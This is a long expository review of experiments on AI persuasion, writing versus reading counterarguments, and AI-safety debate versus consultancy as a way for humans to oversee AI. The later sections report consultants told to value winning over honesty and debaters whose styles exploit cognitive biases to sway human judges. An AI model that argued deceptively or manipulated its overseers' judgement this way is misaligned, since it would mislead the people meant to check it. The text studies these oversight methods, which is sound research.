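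*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and debaters from world championships, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. Because chatbots routinely make cases that would be unusually good for a champion debater, a user can't read as much into a strong case from a chatbot as into one from a debater.

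The gap also depends on the subject. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues in the previous section, arguments for wrong answers rarely persuaded models on elementary mathematics but usually did on moral disputes. If people are similar, a convincing argument deserves more attention when it disputes arithmetic than when it disputes a moral view, because one should expect a convincing argument against a moral view whether or not the view is sound.

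The percentages also depend on the reader, because they describe how often a case seems strong to a particular person. An economist will often notice what is wrong with a bad argument about trade deficits, which puts them near the top row. Someone who judges the same argument by how well it reads may be in the third row, and should ignore it.

#### The reply from checkable facts

A natural objection is that this considers only the quality of a counterargument, when arguments also contain facts. If a chatbot says that a manufacturer has recalled a car for gearbox failures, the user can look up whether the recall happened, and the answer doesn't depend on who asked for the argument or why.

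This is correct but incomplete, because such a fact can justify a large change in belief. Suppose someone is considering a used car and thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is unreliable. If 60% of unreliable models have had a gearbox recall, but only 15% of reliable ones, then confirming that this model had one should raise their estimate to 63%. That is far more than an eloquent case could justify in most rows of the table. So a person who changes their mind because of a chatbot's argument isn't necessarily giving in to it. Dolan reports that Boissin also credits the content of the arguments and thinks a human with the same knowledge could have changed people's beliefs about as much.

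But the facts in an AI's counterargument help only if people check them, and a persuasive model makes checking harder. Hackenburg and colleagues found converging evidence that the AI's advantage over people came from giving more information, quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. People can't look up thirty claims during a conversation, and a claim they haven't checked affects only how good the argument seems. Training and prompting that make models more persuasive can also make them less accurate. Walter fact-checked the arguments in advance, and DiGiuseppe and Robison told their model to stay truthful, but a person who types "argue against me" has neither safeguard unless they add it.

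The buyer should discount even true facts somewhat, because the chatbot went looking for them. It would have mentioned a gearbox recall, a brake recall, a poor crash test or a page of complaints from owners. If 95% of unreliable models and 90% of reliable ones have at least one such blemish, then learning that the chatbot found one should raise the buyer's doubt only from 30% to 31%. The gearbox recall should raise it further, because it is a serious fault that bears directly on reliability, but not as far as 63% if the chatbot could have found something equally bad about most reliable models.

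The buyer can estimate this roughly by asking the chatbot for the case against another car that has an excellent record. If the faults it lists sound just as serious, its case against the first car was probably no stronger than the one it would make against a good car. People can check other beliefs the same way, by asking for the strongest case against a few things they know to be true, on subjects of similar difficulty, and counting how many of the replies would have worried them. This gives them their own estimate of the second column in the table, which is the number they most need and are most likely to underestimate.

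## Writing the opposing case or reading the machine's, and when to ask

In the classic debiasing experiments, people wrote the counterarguments themselves. Having a chatbot write them may remove the part of the exercise that reduced bias, but it may also improve the exercise, because many people are bad at arguing against themselves.

### The argument for writing it yourself

Psychologists call it self-persuasion when people change their own minds by coming up with arguments. People's own arguments have some persuasive advantages over anyone else's. People tend to write down the reasons they find most compelling, and they have no outside persuader to resist. They are also bad at noticing and correcting for influence that comes from their own thinking.

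In *Examining Causal Components and a Mediating Process Underlying Self-Generated Health Arguments*, Baldwin, Rothman and colleagues (2013) say that self-persuasion may be an effective way to get people to change their health habits, but that researchers have not established why it works.

People can also persuade themselves of falsehoods. *Self-Persuasion* reports field experiments at two international debating competitions, where debaters were randomly assigned a side shortly before each debate. Before the debate began, their beliefs about matters of fact had already shifted towards their assigned side, even though the researchers rewarded truthful answers. They had also become more confident in that side's strength. Two debaters with the same information could therefore end up with conflicting beliefs about the same fact, at least one of which was wrong. Writing the case against one's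 own belief pulls the writer away from it in the same way, which is useful if they were too attached to it and harmful if they weren't.

Writers may also persuade themselves partly because they don't check their own work. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* describes experiments in which people were uncritical of their own arguments for wrong answers, but critical and discriminating when the same arguments seemed to come from someone else. This favours reading the machine's case over writing one's own, because a person who wants to be right needs to tell good objections from bad ones, and seems to do this better with someone else's.

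Reading has a drawback too, because it can feel like understanding. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave 85 people at European universities two learning tasks and one of several chatbots. Those with a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Another version, based on research showing that students learn more when they explain material to themselves, took more effort, but its users judged their own understanding most accurately. The tasks didn't involve arguing against a belief, but the gap between confidence and knowledge is a failure of calibration. Koehler's finding about people who came up with their own alternative hypotheses is consistent with this.

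### What people leave out

But people often can't produce the best opposing reasons themselves. They may not know the relevant facts, and in Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, some participants wrote supporting reasons even when asked to contradict their own answer.

Struggling to find reasons can also backfire, as it did for the students who tried to list ten ways a war might have gone. Wanke (1997) describes a similar experiment in which people listed three or seven reasons for or against using public transport. They found it easy to list three and hard to list seven, and those who listed seven reasons against public transport ended up viewing it more favourably than those who listed three.

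People who write the opposing case may persuade themselves less if they first imagine themselves in an opponent's position, according to the IPR Behavioral Insights Research Center's summary of research by Catapano, Tormala and Rucker. The arguments they then write appeal to the opponent's values, which they don't share, so a steelman may not convince the person who needs to hear it. Imagining an opponent who shared the writer's values worked better. Someone worried about the cost of a climate policy, for example, could ask themselves or a chatbot how a person equally worried about cost might still support it.

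A chatbot can also just ask questions and leave the writing to the user. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested this in a survey of 2,036 Americans in April 2024. Everyone in the main groups leaned towards believing a conspiracy theory. One group talked to a chatbot that asked for their reasons and then their doubts, without introducing any facts. Another typed a list of reservations into a text box, and a third listed reasons in favour. All three groups believed the theory less afterwards, by amounts that did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the chatbot worked better than the text box.

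This result may be weaker than it appears. Even people who listed supporting reasons became less convinced, and there was no comparison group that skipped the exercise. Meyer and colleagues had selected ideas that people rated 6 or higher out of 10, and high ratings tend to be lower the second time, as they were in Hruschka and Appel's firefighter group. A fourth group listed reservations about an ordinary claim about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief in it fell about as much. If reflection did cause the drop, it weakened beliefs whether or not they were conspiracy theories, so it made people less confident rather than more accurate.

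### Arguing with an AI from either side

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, come closest to comparing opposing arguments people write themselves with those an AI writes. Their 527 American participants, all Democrats or Republicans, thought they were helping to collect AI training data. The researchers told some to argue for their own view on a political issue and others against it. Most argued for a median of 16 minutes with GPT-5.1, which always opposed their assigned side. The other 58 wrote an essay alone.

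| Task | Who argued against the participant's view | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Defend own view to the AI | AI | Participant |
| Attack own view, with the AI replying | Participant | AI |
| Essay for own view | Nobody | Participant |
| Essay against own view | Participant | Nobody |

The AI also either debated to win or looked for common ground, and some participants could earn £1 for arguing well. Participants could return 14 days later to do the same task on a new issue, and 350 did. The first session's issues included postal voting and oil drilling, and the second's included the war in Ukraine and expanding the Supreme Court.

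Polarization fell more when the AI supplied the opposing case than when participants argued it themselves. Zhu and colleagues measured how much better participants thought of people who agreed with them on the issue than of people who disagreed. This gap shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more among participants who defended their own view to the AI than among those who attacked it. The defenders' opinions also moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side. Zhu and colleagues had expected the reverse, because students who argue against their own position in classroom debates tend to become less polarized.

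But participants who attacked their own view also had to read a fluent defence of it. Zhu and colleagues think that watching a knowledgeable chatbot back their real opinion discouraged them from reconsidering it. A comparison with participants who wrote essays alone supports this. Among people who argued against their own view, those who did so with the AI reported less understanding of the other side's perspective straight afterwards than the essay writers (d = 0.53). But among people who argued for their own view, those who did so with the AI reported much more of this understanding than the essay writers (d = 0.74), who had met no opposing arguments.

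Someone deciding whether to write the opposing case or ask an AI for it would want to compare people who read the AI's case with people who wrote one alone. The other results allow a rough estimate. On feelings towards opponents, reading the AI's case did better than attacking one's own view with the AI present, by 0.21. Attacking one's own view alone also did better than doing it with the AI, but by a negligible 0.08. Reading therefore did better than writing alone by about 0.13, a difference that could easily be chance with 58 people split between two essay tasks. On immediate understanding of the other side, the people who wrote alone probably did better than those who read, because the two AI groups differed by much less than 0.53. The experiment therefore gives a reason not to argue against yourself while a chatbot argues back, but hardly any reason to prefer reading the opposing case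 to writing it alone.

The benefit of writing may also come later. Between the sessions, people who had attacked their own view with the AI became slightly more inclined in general to see things from other people's perspectives (d = 0.17). Zhu and colleagues compare this to the sleeper effect, in which people forget what made them discount an argument sooner than they forget the argument. Here, participants would have forgotten the AI's defence of their view and remembered their own attack on it. The analysis was exploratory and left out the third of participants who did not come back. Only ten essay writers were available for comparison, and there was no significant change in perspective-taking over the whole experiment.

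The chatbot's manner made a difference only for participants who argued against their own view. Their feelings towards opponents improved more when the AI looked for common ground than when it tried to win (d = 0.26). The bonus made them report more understanding of the other side but didn't make them less polarized. Of those told to argue against their own view with the AI, 17.3% failed to do so. Zhu and colleagues kept them in the analysis, which probably made the effects of arguing against oneself look smaller but gives a fair picture of what happens when people are told to do it.

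All these outcomes are attitudes. A person can think better of people who oppose postal voting, and move somewhat towards their position, without learning any more about whether postal voting is a good idea. The participants also had not asked for counterarguments.

### Early or late access to a chatbot

A user who wants to do some of the thinking alone has to decide when to consult the chatbot. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 people in the United States. Each played a city council member in a town where a company had contaminated the water. The company offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants read seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's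 founder. They then wrote an essay explaining whether the city should accept the offer.

Participants had 10 or 30 minutes. They could use GPT-4o, with the documents already loaded, during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors. A model scored the essays, and a researcher checked 100 participants' scores by hand.

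To measure myside bias, Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments for and against accepting the offer and took the difference. An essay with five arguments against and one in favour scores 4, and a perfectly balanced essay scores 0. These are the averages for people who had 30 minutes:

| | Access in first third | Access throughout | Access in last third | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
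| Valid arguments | 4.56 | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.12 |
| Myside bias | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Documents recalled, out of 7 | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

Late access and continuous access both significantly reduced myside bias compared with no access, but probably in different ways. Assuming each argument supported one side or the other, people with no access gave an average of 4.8 arguments for the side they favoured and 0.4 for the other. People with late access gave 4.3 and 0.9, so they gave more arguments for the other side. People with continuous access gave 3.9 and 0.5, and looked more balanced mainly because they gave fewer arguments for their own side. Zhi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. People with continuous access also remembered significantly less of the documents than those who worked alone.

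With 10 minutes, the order reversed. People who had the chatbot at the start wrote the best essays, averaging 3.80, and those who got it at the end wrote the worst, averaging 1.86. Of those who got it at the end, 38% made little or no use of it, presumably because they were rushing to finish. With 30 minutes, no two kinds of access differed statistically significantly in essay score, though overall the effect of timing clearly depended on how much time people had.

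People who worked without AI access were about equally one-sided whether they had 10 minutes or 30. The difference between the number of arguments on each side was 82% of the total after 10 minutes and 86% after 30. Zhi and colleagues suggest that thinking alone for a long time entrenches one-sided reasoning, because the bias score was higher after 30 minutes (4.41) than after 10 (2.49), but most of that increase comes from longer essays.

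#### What people did with late access

For the 48 people who had enough time and late access to the chatbot, Zhi and colleagues also compared the essays as they stood just before access with the final versions. Fifteen people reduced their myside bias. Eight who had given only arguments against the offer added about two in favour, which the chatbot had also mentioned. One of them had decided and written the essay before asking the chatbot whether the city should accept. The chatbot listed pros and cons, and the participant added a few of the pros, such as immediate financial relief and an end to the litigation.

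So about two thirds did not become more balanced during that time. Nobody had told them to look for counterarguments, and the most common use of late access was to seek reassurance about arguments they had already made (31%). Only 21% used the chatbot to set out pros and cons. People who explicitly ask for the case against their decision might well do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

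A small pilot by Choi (2026), *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, also suggests that AI use alone does little to make people argue against their own position. Participants decided whether a company should tell customers about a product defect, and everyone was asked to consider counterarguments. Those who had to use AI considered more kinds of perspective, such as legal and technical ones (2.30 on average, compared with 0.87 for people who couldn't use it). They gave only slightly more kinds of counterargument to their own position (1.96 against 1.47, not a significant difference). In a group that could choose whether to use AI, six of the seven people who described their AI use had not used any. The evidence is weak because Choi had only 29 participants and recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random.

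The myside bias score measures how balanced an essay is, and a balanced essay can be less accurate than a one-sided one. If the documents had strongly favoured rejecting the offer, an essay with four good arguments against it and none in favour might have been the most accurate. The council's decision had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether people who added arguments for the other side judged the offer any better.

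### Which order to use

Thinking before asking the AI has the most evidence behind it, provided there is enough time. Zhi and colleagues cite similar results in other areas. A chatbot's explanations helped mathematics students more after they had tried the problems, and writers produced more original ideas when they used a model only in the second half of a task.

*Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports two experiments on accuracy, in which 807 adults made 4,564 predictions. They estimated how likely an event was, explained their reasoning to a model that either agreed or disagreed, and then gave a final estimate. When the first prediction was wrong, people whose model disagreed ended up more accurate than people whose model agreed, mainly because they more often moved towards what actually happened. When the first prediction was already accurate,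 talking to the model made it worse. Some of that harm is unavoidable, because a very accurate prediction can hardly change without getting worse. Whether a user gains overall therefore depends on how good their first predictions usually are, as the first section's formula implies. Everyone made a prediction before talking to the model, so the experiments can't show whether thinking first helped. A later section covers AI critiques of people's first decisions.

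Thinking first is risky if people think only of reasons for their belief, as O'Brien's students did when they named a suspect and explained their choice. So it is probably worth writing down at least one reason against the belief, as well as the reasons for it, before opening the chatbot.

Asking first is sensible when time is short, as it was for the people with 10 minutes. But people with early access mostly used the chatbot to summarise the documents, check facts or supply text for the essay, which is different from asking for counterarguments before forming a view. Zhi and colleagues suspect that starting with the chatbot anchored people to early ideas. Reading an opposing argument first might do the same, though none of these experiments tested that.

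They also didn't test having the user write the opposing case and the AI then improve it, which may be the most promising order. The user would still have to think of reasons, and the AI would supply facts the user doesn't know. This could go wrong if the user asks only for an improvement, because a chatbot can improve the wording of a weak objection without making the argument stronger. It would be better to ask what the case leaves out.

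The user would then have to decide which of the AI's additions to accept, and could borrow a procedure from *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on AI suggestions for students' writing. One group of 65 students had to accept or reject each suggestion separately and write a brief justification for each decision. Someone doing this with an opposing case would have to say why each new objection was good or bad, which is harder when an objection only sounds convincing.

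## One opposing argument compared with arguments for both sides

A user who wants to test a belief can ask a chatbot for the case against it, or for the best case on each side. Most experiments that compare the two come from AI safety researchers studying how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers have tested the idea mainly on questions with known answers, so they can measure whether people became more accurate.

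### Debate and consultancy step by step

In a debate, the researchers give two copies of an AI model the same question and assign them opposite answers. A human judge first answers the question alone and says how confident they are. Both copies then present their cases, and in later rounds each replies to the other. In some versions the judge can also question them. After the last round, usually the third, the judge answers again.

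In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer that the researchers assign at random, however weak the case is, so the answer is wrong about half the time. The judge can question the AI between rounds but never hears from the other side. Researchers use consultancy as the standard that debate has to beat.

Because the assignment is random, the consultant supports the judge's first answer in about half of the sessions and opposes it in the rest. When it opposes the answer, the judge is in much the same position as a user who has typed "argue against me". Both have already taken a side and hear only the other side, from an AI that is following an instruction. The user knows about the instruction, but the judge may mistake the disagreement for the AI's real opinion and give it more weight than a user would.

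### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tried both set-ups in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using GPT-4o for every debater and consultant. They recruited 68 Americans as judges. Half had mainstream beliefs about the pandemic, and half were sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. People with mainstream beliefs can get such claims wrong too. The AIs could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, which the judges couldn't read for themselves.

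Each set-up produced 448 sessions of about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final ten-point gap was statistically significant.

Those consultancy figures combine sessions in which the AI took the judge's side with sessions in which it argued against them. Only the opposed judges resemble users who ask for counterarguments. The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report are detailed enough to work out how many answers changed in each direction:

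| | One AI, opposing the judge | One AI, agreeing with the judge | Two AIs debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 223 | 225 | 448 |
| Right at first | 140 (62.8%) | 135 (60.0%) | 283 (63.2%) |
| Right answers abandoned (h) | 71 of 140 (50.7%) | 14 of 135 (10.4%) | 43 of 283 (15.2%) |
| Wrong answers corrected (b) | 62 of 83 (74.7%) | 17 of 90 (18.9%) | 74 of 165 (44.8%) |
| Right at the end | 131 (58.7%) | 138 (61.3%) | 314 (70.1%) |
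| b/h | 1.47 | 1.82 | 2.95 |
| b/h needed for accuracy to rise | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.72 |

With a single opponent, judges corrected three quarters of their wrong answers but kept only 49.3% of their right ones, and accuracy fell by four points. Judges who started out wrong were 1.47 times as likely to switch as judges who started out right, but because 62.8% were right at first, that ratio had to exceed 1.69 for accuracy to rise. At the same two switching rates, accuracy would have risen in a group that started with less than about 60% right.

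The fall is nine answers out of 223 and could easily be chance. An AI that argued against people changed their answers in 60% of sessions but did not make those answers detectably more accurate.

Judges of the debates finished seven points above their starting accuracy because they were more selective about which answers they changed. They corrected 45% of their wrong answers, compared with 75% for the opposed judges, but gave up only 15% of their right ones, compared with 51%. They changed their answers in only 26% of sessions, but general caution doesn't explain their gain, since it could at most have brought the opposed judges back to the 62.8% they started from.

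Calibration followed the same pattern. The Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Consultancy also made judges with mainstream beliefs considerably more confident in the wrong answers they kept.

#### Sceptics and mainstream judges

The advantage of debate came mostly from the judges with mainstream beliefs, who finished 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Both groups gained about seven points from debate, but sceptics also gained five from consultancy.

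The difference is clearest in the sessions where the AI opposed the judge. Mainstream judges abandoned 46 of their 76 right answers, and their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Sceptics abandoned only 25 of their 64 right answers and corrected nearly as large a share of their wrong ones as mainstream judges did. Their accuracy rose from 59.8% to 65.4%. The groups are small, and the sceptics' gain is only six answers, but it is plausible that people who distrust official sources are also harder for a chatbot with a list of citations to mislead.

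#### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers did not assign judges to the two set-ups at random. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice, and the researchers had left out the least careful ones. Judges started both sets of sessions with similar accuracy, which suggests that the chosen judges didn't know much more about COVID-19 than the full group. But they may well have been better at weighing arguments, which is the ability that debate seemed to improve.

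The consultant was also told that winning mattered more than complete honesty. A chatbot simply asked to argue the other side might be more honest, and so might talk fewer people out of right answers.

### The same comparison with a stronger model

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than GPT-4o. Newer models have since surpassed Opus 4.5, and experiments with human judges apparently haven't yet used the models released in 2026.

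The 507 participants each chose between two statements on a technical subject that few people know much about, such as supersonic aviation. One pair was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants started with a correct general belief about their subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft have existed. Each person judged only one question, so nobody carried over practice from one set-up to the other.

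Four of the groups answered the same question before and after hearing the AI. The group sizes below follow from the reported percentages:

| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, ahead of a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, ahead of a discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

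Carro and colleagues emphasise the second row, the only one of the four in which accuracy changed significantly. But only 41.3% of that group were right at first, well below the other groups and below the 50% that people would get by tossing a coin. From that starting point, accuracy rises if b/h exceeds 0.70, so it can rise even if people with right answers switch more readily than people with wrong ones. If everyone in the group had replaced their first answer with a coin toss, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine percentage points.

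The last two groups are useful because they read their debates alone and answered again before any discussion began. They also started at about the same accuracy as the consultancy group. Neither group's gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three debate groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten points instead of sixteen, while the consultancy group lost two or three. The effect is in the same direction as in the COVID-19 experiment and roughly the same size.

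After a debate, more confident people were somewhat more likely to be right. Among those at least 85% confident, 75% were right, compared with about 61% of everyone in that analysis. Even the most confident people were therefore overconfident. Consultancy raised confidence without raising accuracy, as it had in the COVID-19 experiment.

Carro and colleagues don't give separate results for people whom the consultant opposed, so their data can't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 would turn as many right answers into wrong ones as GPT-4o did. They also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject-matter experts checked them.

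### When the AI is usually right

A consultant is right only about half the time. Most people consult chatbots expecting them to be right much more often, and the usual danger then is believing the AI too readily. In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguments for both answers protect people from this.

In the first of their two studies, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave the probability that their own guess was right. Half of them then read two arguments by GPT-4, one for each answer. All participants then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and gave a final probability. The researchers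 had chosen the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four.

The extra arguments did not significantly improve accuracy. People who read them ended up right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who did not. Anyone who accepted the model's answer to every question would have been right 75% of the time.

The arguments did make people defer less to the model. After talking to it, participants who had read neither argument multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about five, on average, while those who had read both multiplied them by about three. Those who had read both were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and not detectably less accurate on the ones it got right. The improvement was large (p < 0.001), though the analysis was exploratory. Because the model was wrong on only one question in four, an improvement of 16 points on those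 questions would raise overall accuracy by four points, which is also the gap between the groups.

But calibration got worse. The Brier score was 0.376 for people who read both arguments and 0.329 for those who did not. (These scores are implausibly high for people who were right about 70% of the time, unless the researchers summed the errors on both answers, which doubles the score.) Recchia and colleagues explain that people who hadn't read the arguments trusted the model more, which usually helped because the model was usually right. Reading the arguments reduced that confidence without adding much accuracy. With a less reliable model, the same loss of confidence would probably have improved the score.

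In the second study, 106 people saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 such questions and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The model's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help. Participants who got it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. After the research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Checking an AI's facts works only if people recognise an error when they come across it, and non-experts researching surgery or Lojban often didn't.

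### When people choose which side to read

In all the experiments so far, the researchers decided which arguments people saw. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, let people decide for themselves. They built a system in which characters played by GPT-4 argue with one another about a controversial question, each from the viewpoint of a different profession. Users could add, replace or remove characters. The researchers compared this system with a search tool that lists arguments for and against side by side.

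They tested the two systems on 40 people aged 18 to 34 and analysed the data from 39 of them. An eye tracker recorded which arguments each person read. Everyone explored four questions with each system, on subjects such as abortion, animal testing and universal basic income, and rated their own position before and after.

The debates did not lead people to read more of the opposing side. After an adjustment for the number of characters on each side, people spent 52% of their reading time on opposing arguments in the debates and 54% in the lists, a difference that was not significant. Opinions moved slightly away from people's initial positions with both systems, with no detectable difference between the two.

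Participants tended to pick characters who agreed with them, choosing on average about one fewer opponent than supporter. Those who chose a larger share of opponents also changed their views more (a correlation of 0.38), though this may be because people who were already open to persuasion picked more opponents. In interviews, many participants said they had deliberately looked for both sides.

The published reading times probably make the debate system look better than it was. Shi and colleagues adjusted the times as though a user who picked one opponent and three supporters had picked equal numbers of each. They also left out sessions in which someone read only one side, which happened in the debate system because users had picked characters from only one side.

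Participants who scored as less open-minded on a questionnaire read less of the opposing side, and the debate system appeared to weaken this tendency. Shi and colleagues call this a buffering effect, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.085 for reading time and 0.150 for the number of times people's eyes rested on the text).

Both systems offered arguments for each side, so the study can't show whether presenting both sides works better than presenting one. Its questions also have no correct answers. It does show a practical problem with asking for both sides, which is that users who control the discussion can steer it back towards what they already think. Chatbot users have the same freedom, since they decide which points to follow up and when to stop reading.

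### Style and speaking order

Even when someone reads both sides in full, the better-presented side may win. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AIs debate who was guilty in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The 369 participants hadn't read the stories, so they had to rely on the debaters' accounts alone. Each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

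In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a common weakness in human judgement, without changing the facts of the case. They left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the AI arguing that side never adapted its reply to the new style. The rewritten side had the true answer in some debates but not in others.

On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Every style moved verdicts in that direction, but no single style had a significant effect on its own. The average shift is slightly larger than the seven points that debate added to accuracy in the COVID-19 experiment, so a difference in presentation could plausibly cancel the benefit of hearing both sides if it favoured the wrong side.

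The effect of style may be smaller in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if the new style had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so they tested debates in which style was likely to matter. They also told the AIs to argue in these ways, so the experiment doesn't show how often a chatbot would do so unprompted.

Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used the style, and they had favoured that side less often than everyone else (48% compared with 63%). Recognising the style may have protected them from its influence. Alternatively, because the question came after the verdict, people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

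Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, which is risky because the order never changed within a story. The side accusing the real culprit always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder to solve. If order does matter this much, a user should care which case a chatbot puts first, and could ask for them again in reverse order.

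The average of those figures is 52%, hardly better than guessing. For the innocent suspect in each story, the researchers picked the one readers most often suspected, so the task was meant to be hard. Even so, two AIs arguing over the same facts gave these judges very little help. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations such as motive. Looking at physical evidence may help, or the clues in these stories may just have happened to be physical.

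### What might reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared with arguments for both sides. Rahman and Carro and their colleagues used an advocate, an AI that argues for whatever answer it has been given. A judge who always follows the advocate is right about half the time. Recchia and colleagues used an adviser, an AI that gives the answer it thinks is correct. A judge who always followed their adviser would have been right 75% of the time. Judges did better with arguments for both sides than with the advocate, but not better than with the adviser.

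A chatbot acts as an advocate when a user asks it to argue against them. This evidence suggests that users would do better to ask for both cases. They might do better still to ask for the answer, if the question has one and the model is likely to know it. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, AI models also served as judges and chose between the statements before seeing any arguments. GPT-5.2 picked the right one 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93% of the time. After reading debates by Claude Opus 4.5 on the same subjects, people were right between 54% and 63% of the time.

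This shortcut doesn't solve the problem debate was meant to solve, because supervisors can't rely on an AI they don't yet trust to tell them whether it is right. It also fails on questions the model gets wrong, which were the ones where Recchia's participants benefited from seeing both arguments. The two requests could therefore work well together, with a plain question first and then a request for the case for each answer if a mistake would be serious. The plain question should leave out what the user believes, for the reasons given in the discussion of sycophancy.

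#### Whether the two sides answer each other

The COVID-19 debaters attacked each other's claims over three rounds. When Rahman and colleagues had two models look for persuasion strategies in the transcripts, both models detected conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates, compared with around half of the consultancy sessions. In Recchia's study, by contrast, neither argument responded to the other. Readers who knew no Lojban saw two confident paragraphs about its grammar, and nobody pointed out which one contained the error.

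None of these experiments had people read the same pair of arguments with and without replies, so it is uncertain how much the replies help. Some of the benefit probably comes from just seeing both cases. Recchia and colleagues mention a 2024 paper by Samuel Arnesen and others that tested "double consultancy", in which the judge gets a separate argument for each answer. It was the strongest alternative to debate that they tried.

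#### What the debaters know

Replies help only if a debater knows something that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues think debate works best when it supplies missing information, and earlier results mostly fit that view. In the past experiments they review, short debates failed to help people with difficult reading questions, but debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could read the source text. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used AI judges, found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

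The results from Carro's own AI judges fit this less well. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The researchers tentatively suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters for their debates to help it much.

It would also explain the results with detective stories. Both debaters had the same story and no outside facts, and the right answer depended on how to interpret a few clues. Style could matter more there than in a dispute over whether a particular drug trial took place.

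Personal dilemmas have the same problem as the detective stories, because both sides of the debate would have only the few sentences the user typed to argue from.

#### How persuasive the model is

The choice between one side and two probably matters more as models improve. As Recchia and colleagues report, Akbir Khan and others found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, who argue one side unopposed, and became less accurate as a result. In debates, according to Carro and colleagues, the same work found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. A persuasive advocate for a false answer can badly mislead a judge who hears only that side, but an equally persuasive opponent can expose the error. Khan's debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so this may not hold when neither side has information the judge lacks.

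#### Setting up a debate by hand

A chatbot reply that gives "the case for" and "the case against" differs from a debate because the same model writes both cases, usually without rebuttals, and may argue one more forcefully than the other. A user can get closer to the set-up that worked by opening two separate chats and asking each for the best case for a different answer, without saying which answer they favour. They can then paste each case into the other chat and ask for the most serious factual error or omission in it.

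No participant in these experiments did this, or even asked for counterarguments. Two or three rounds would take a few minutes, not much longer than the judges of the COVID-19 debates spent on each claim. The user should also decide in advance how many rounds to run, because otherwise they can stop right after an argument for their own side.

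## AI critics in individual decisions

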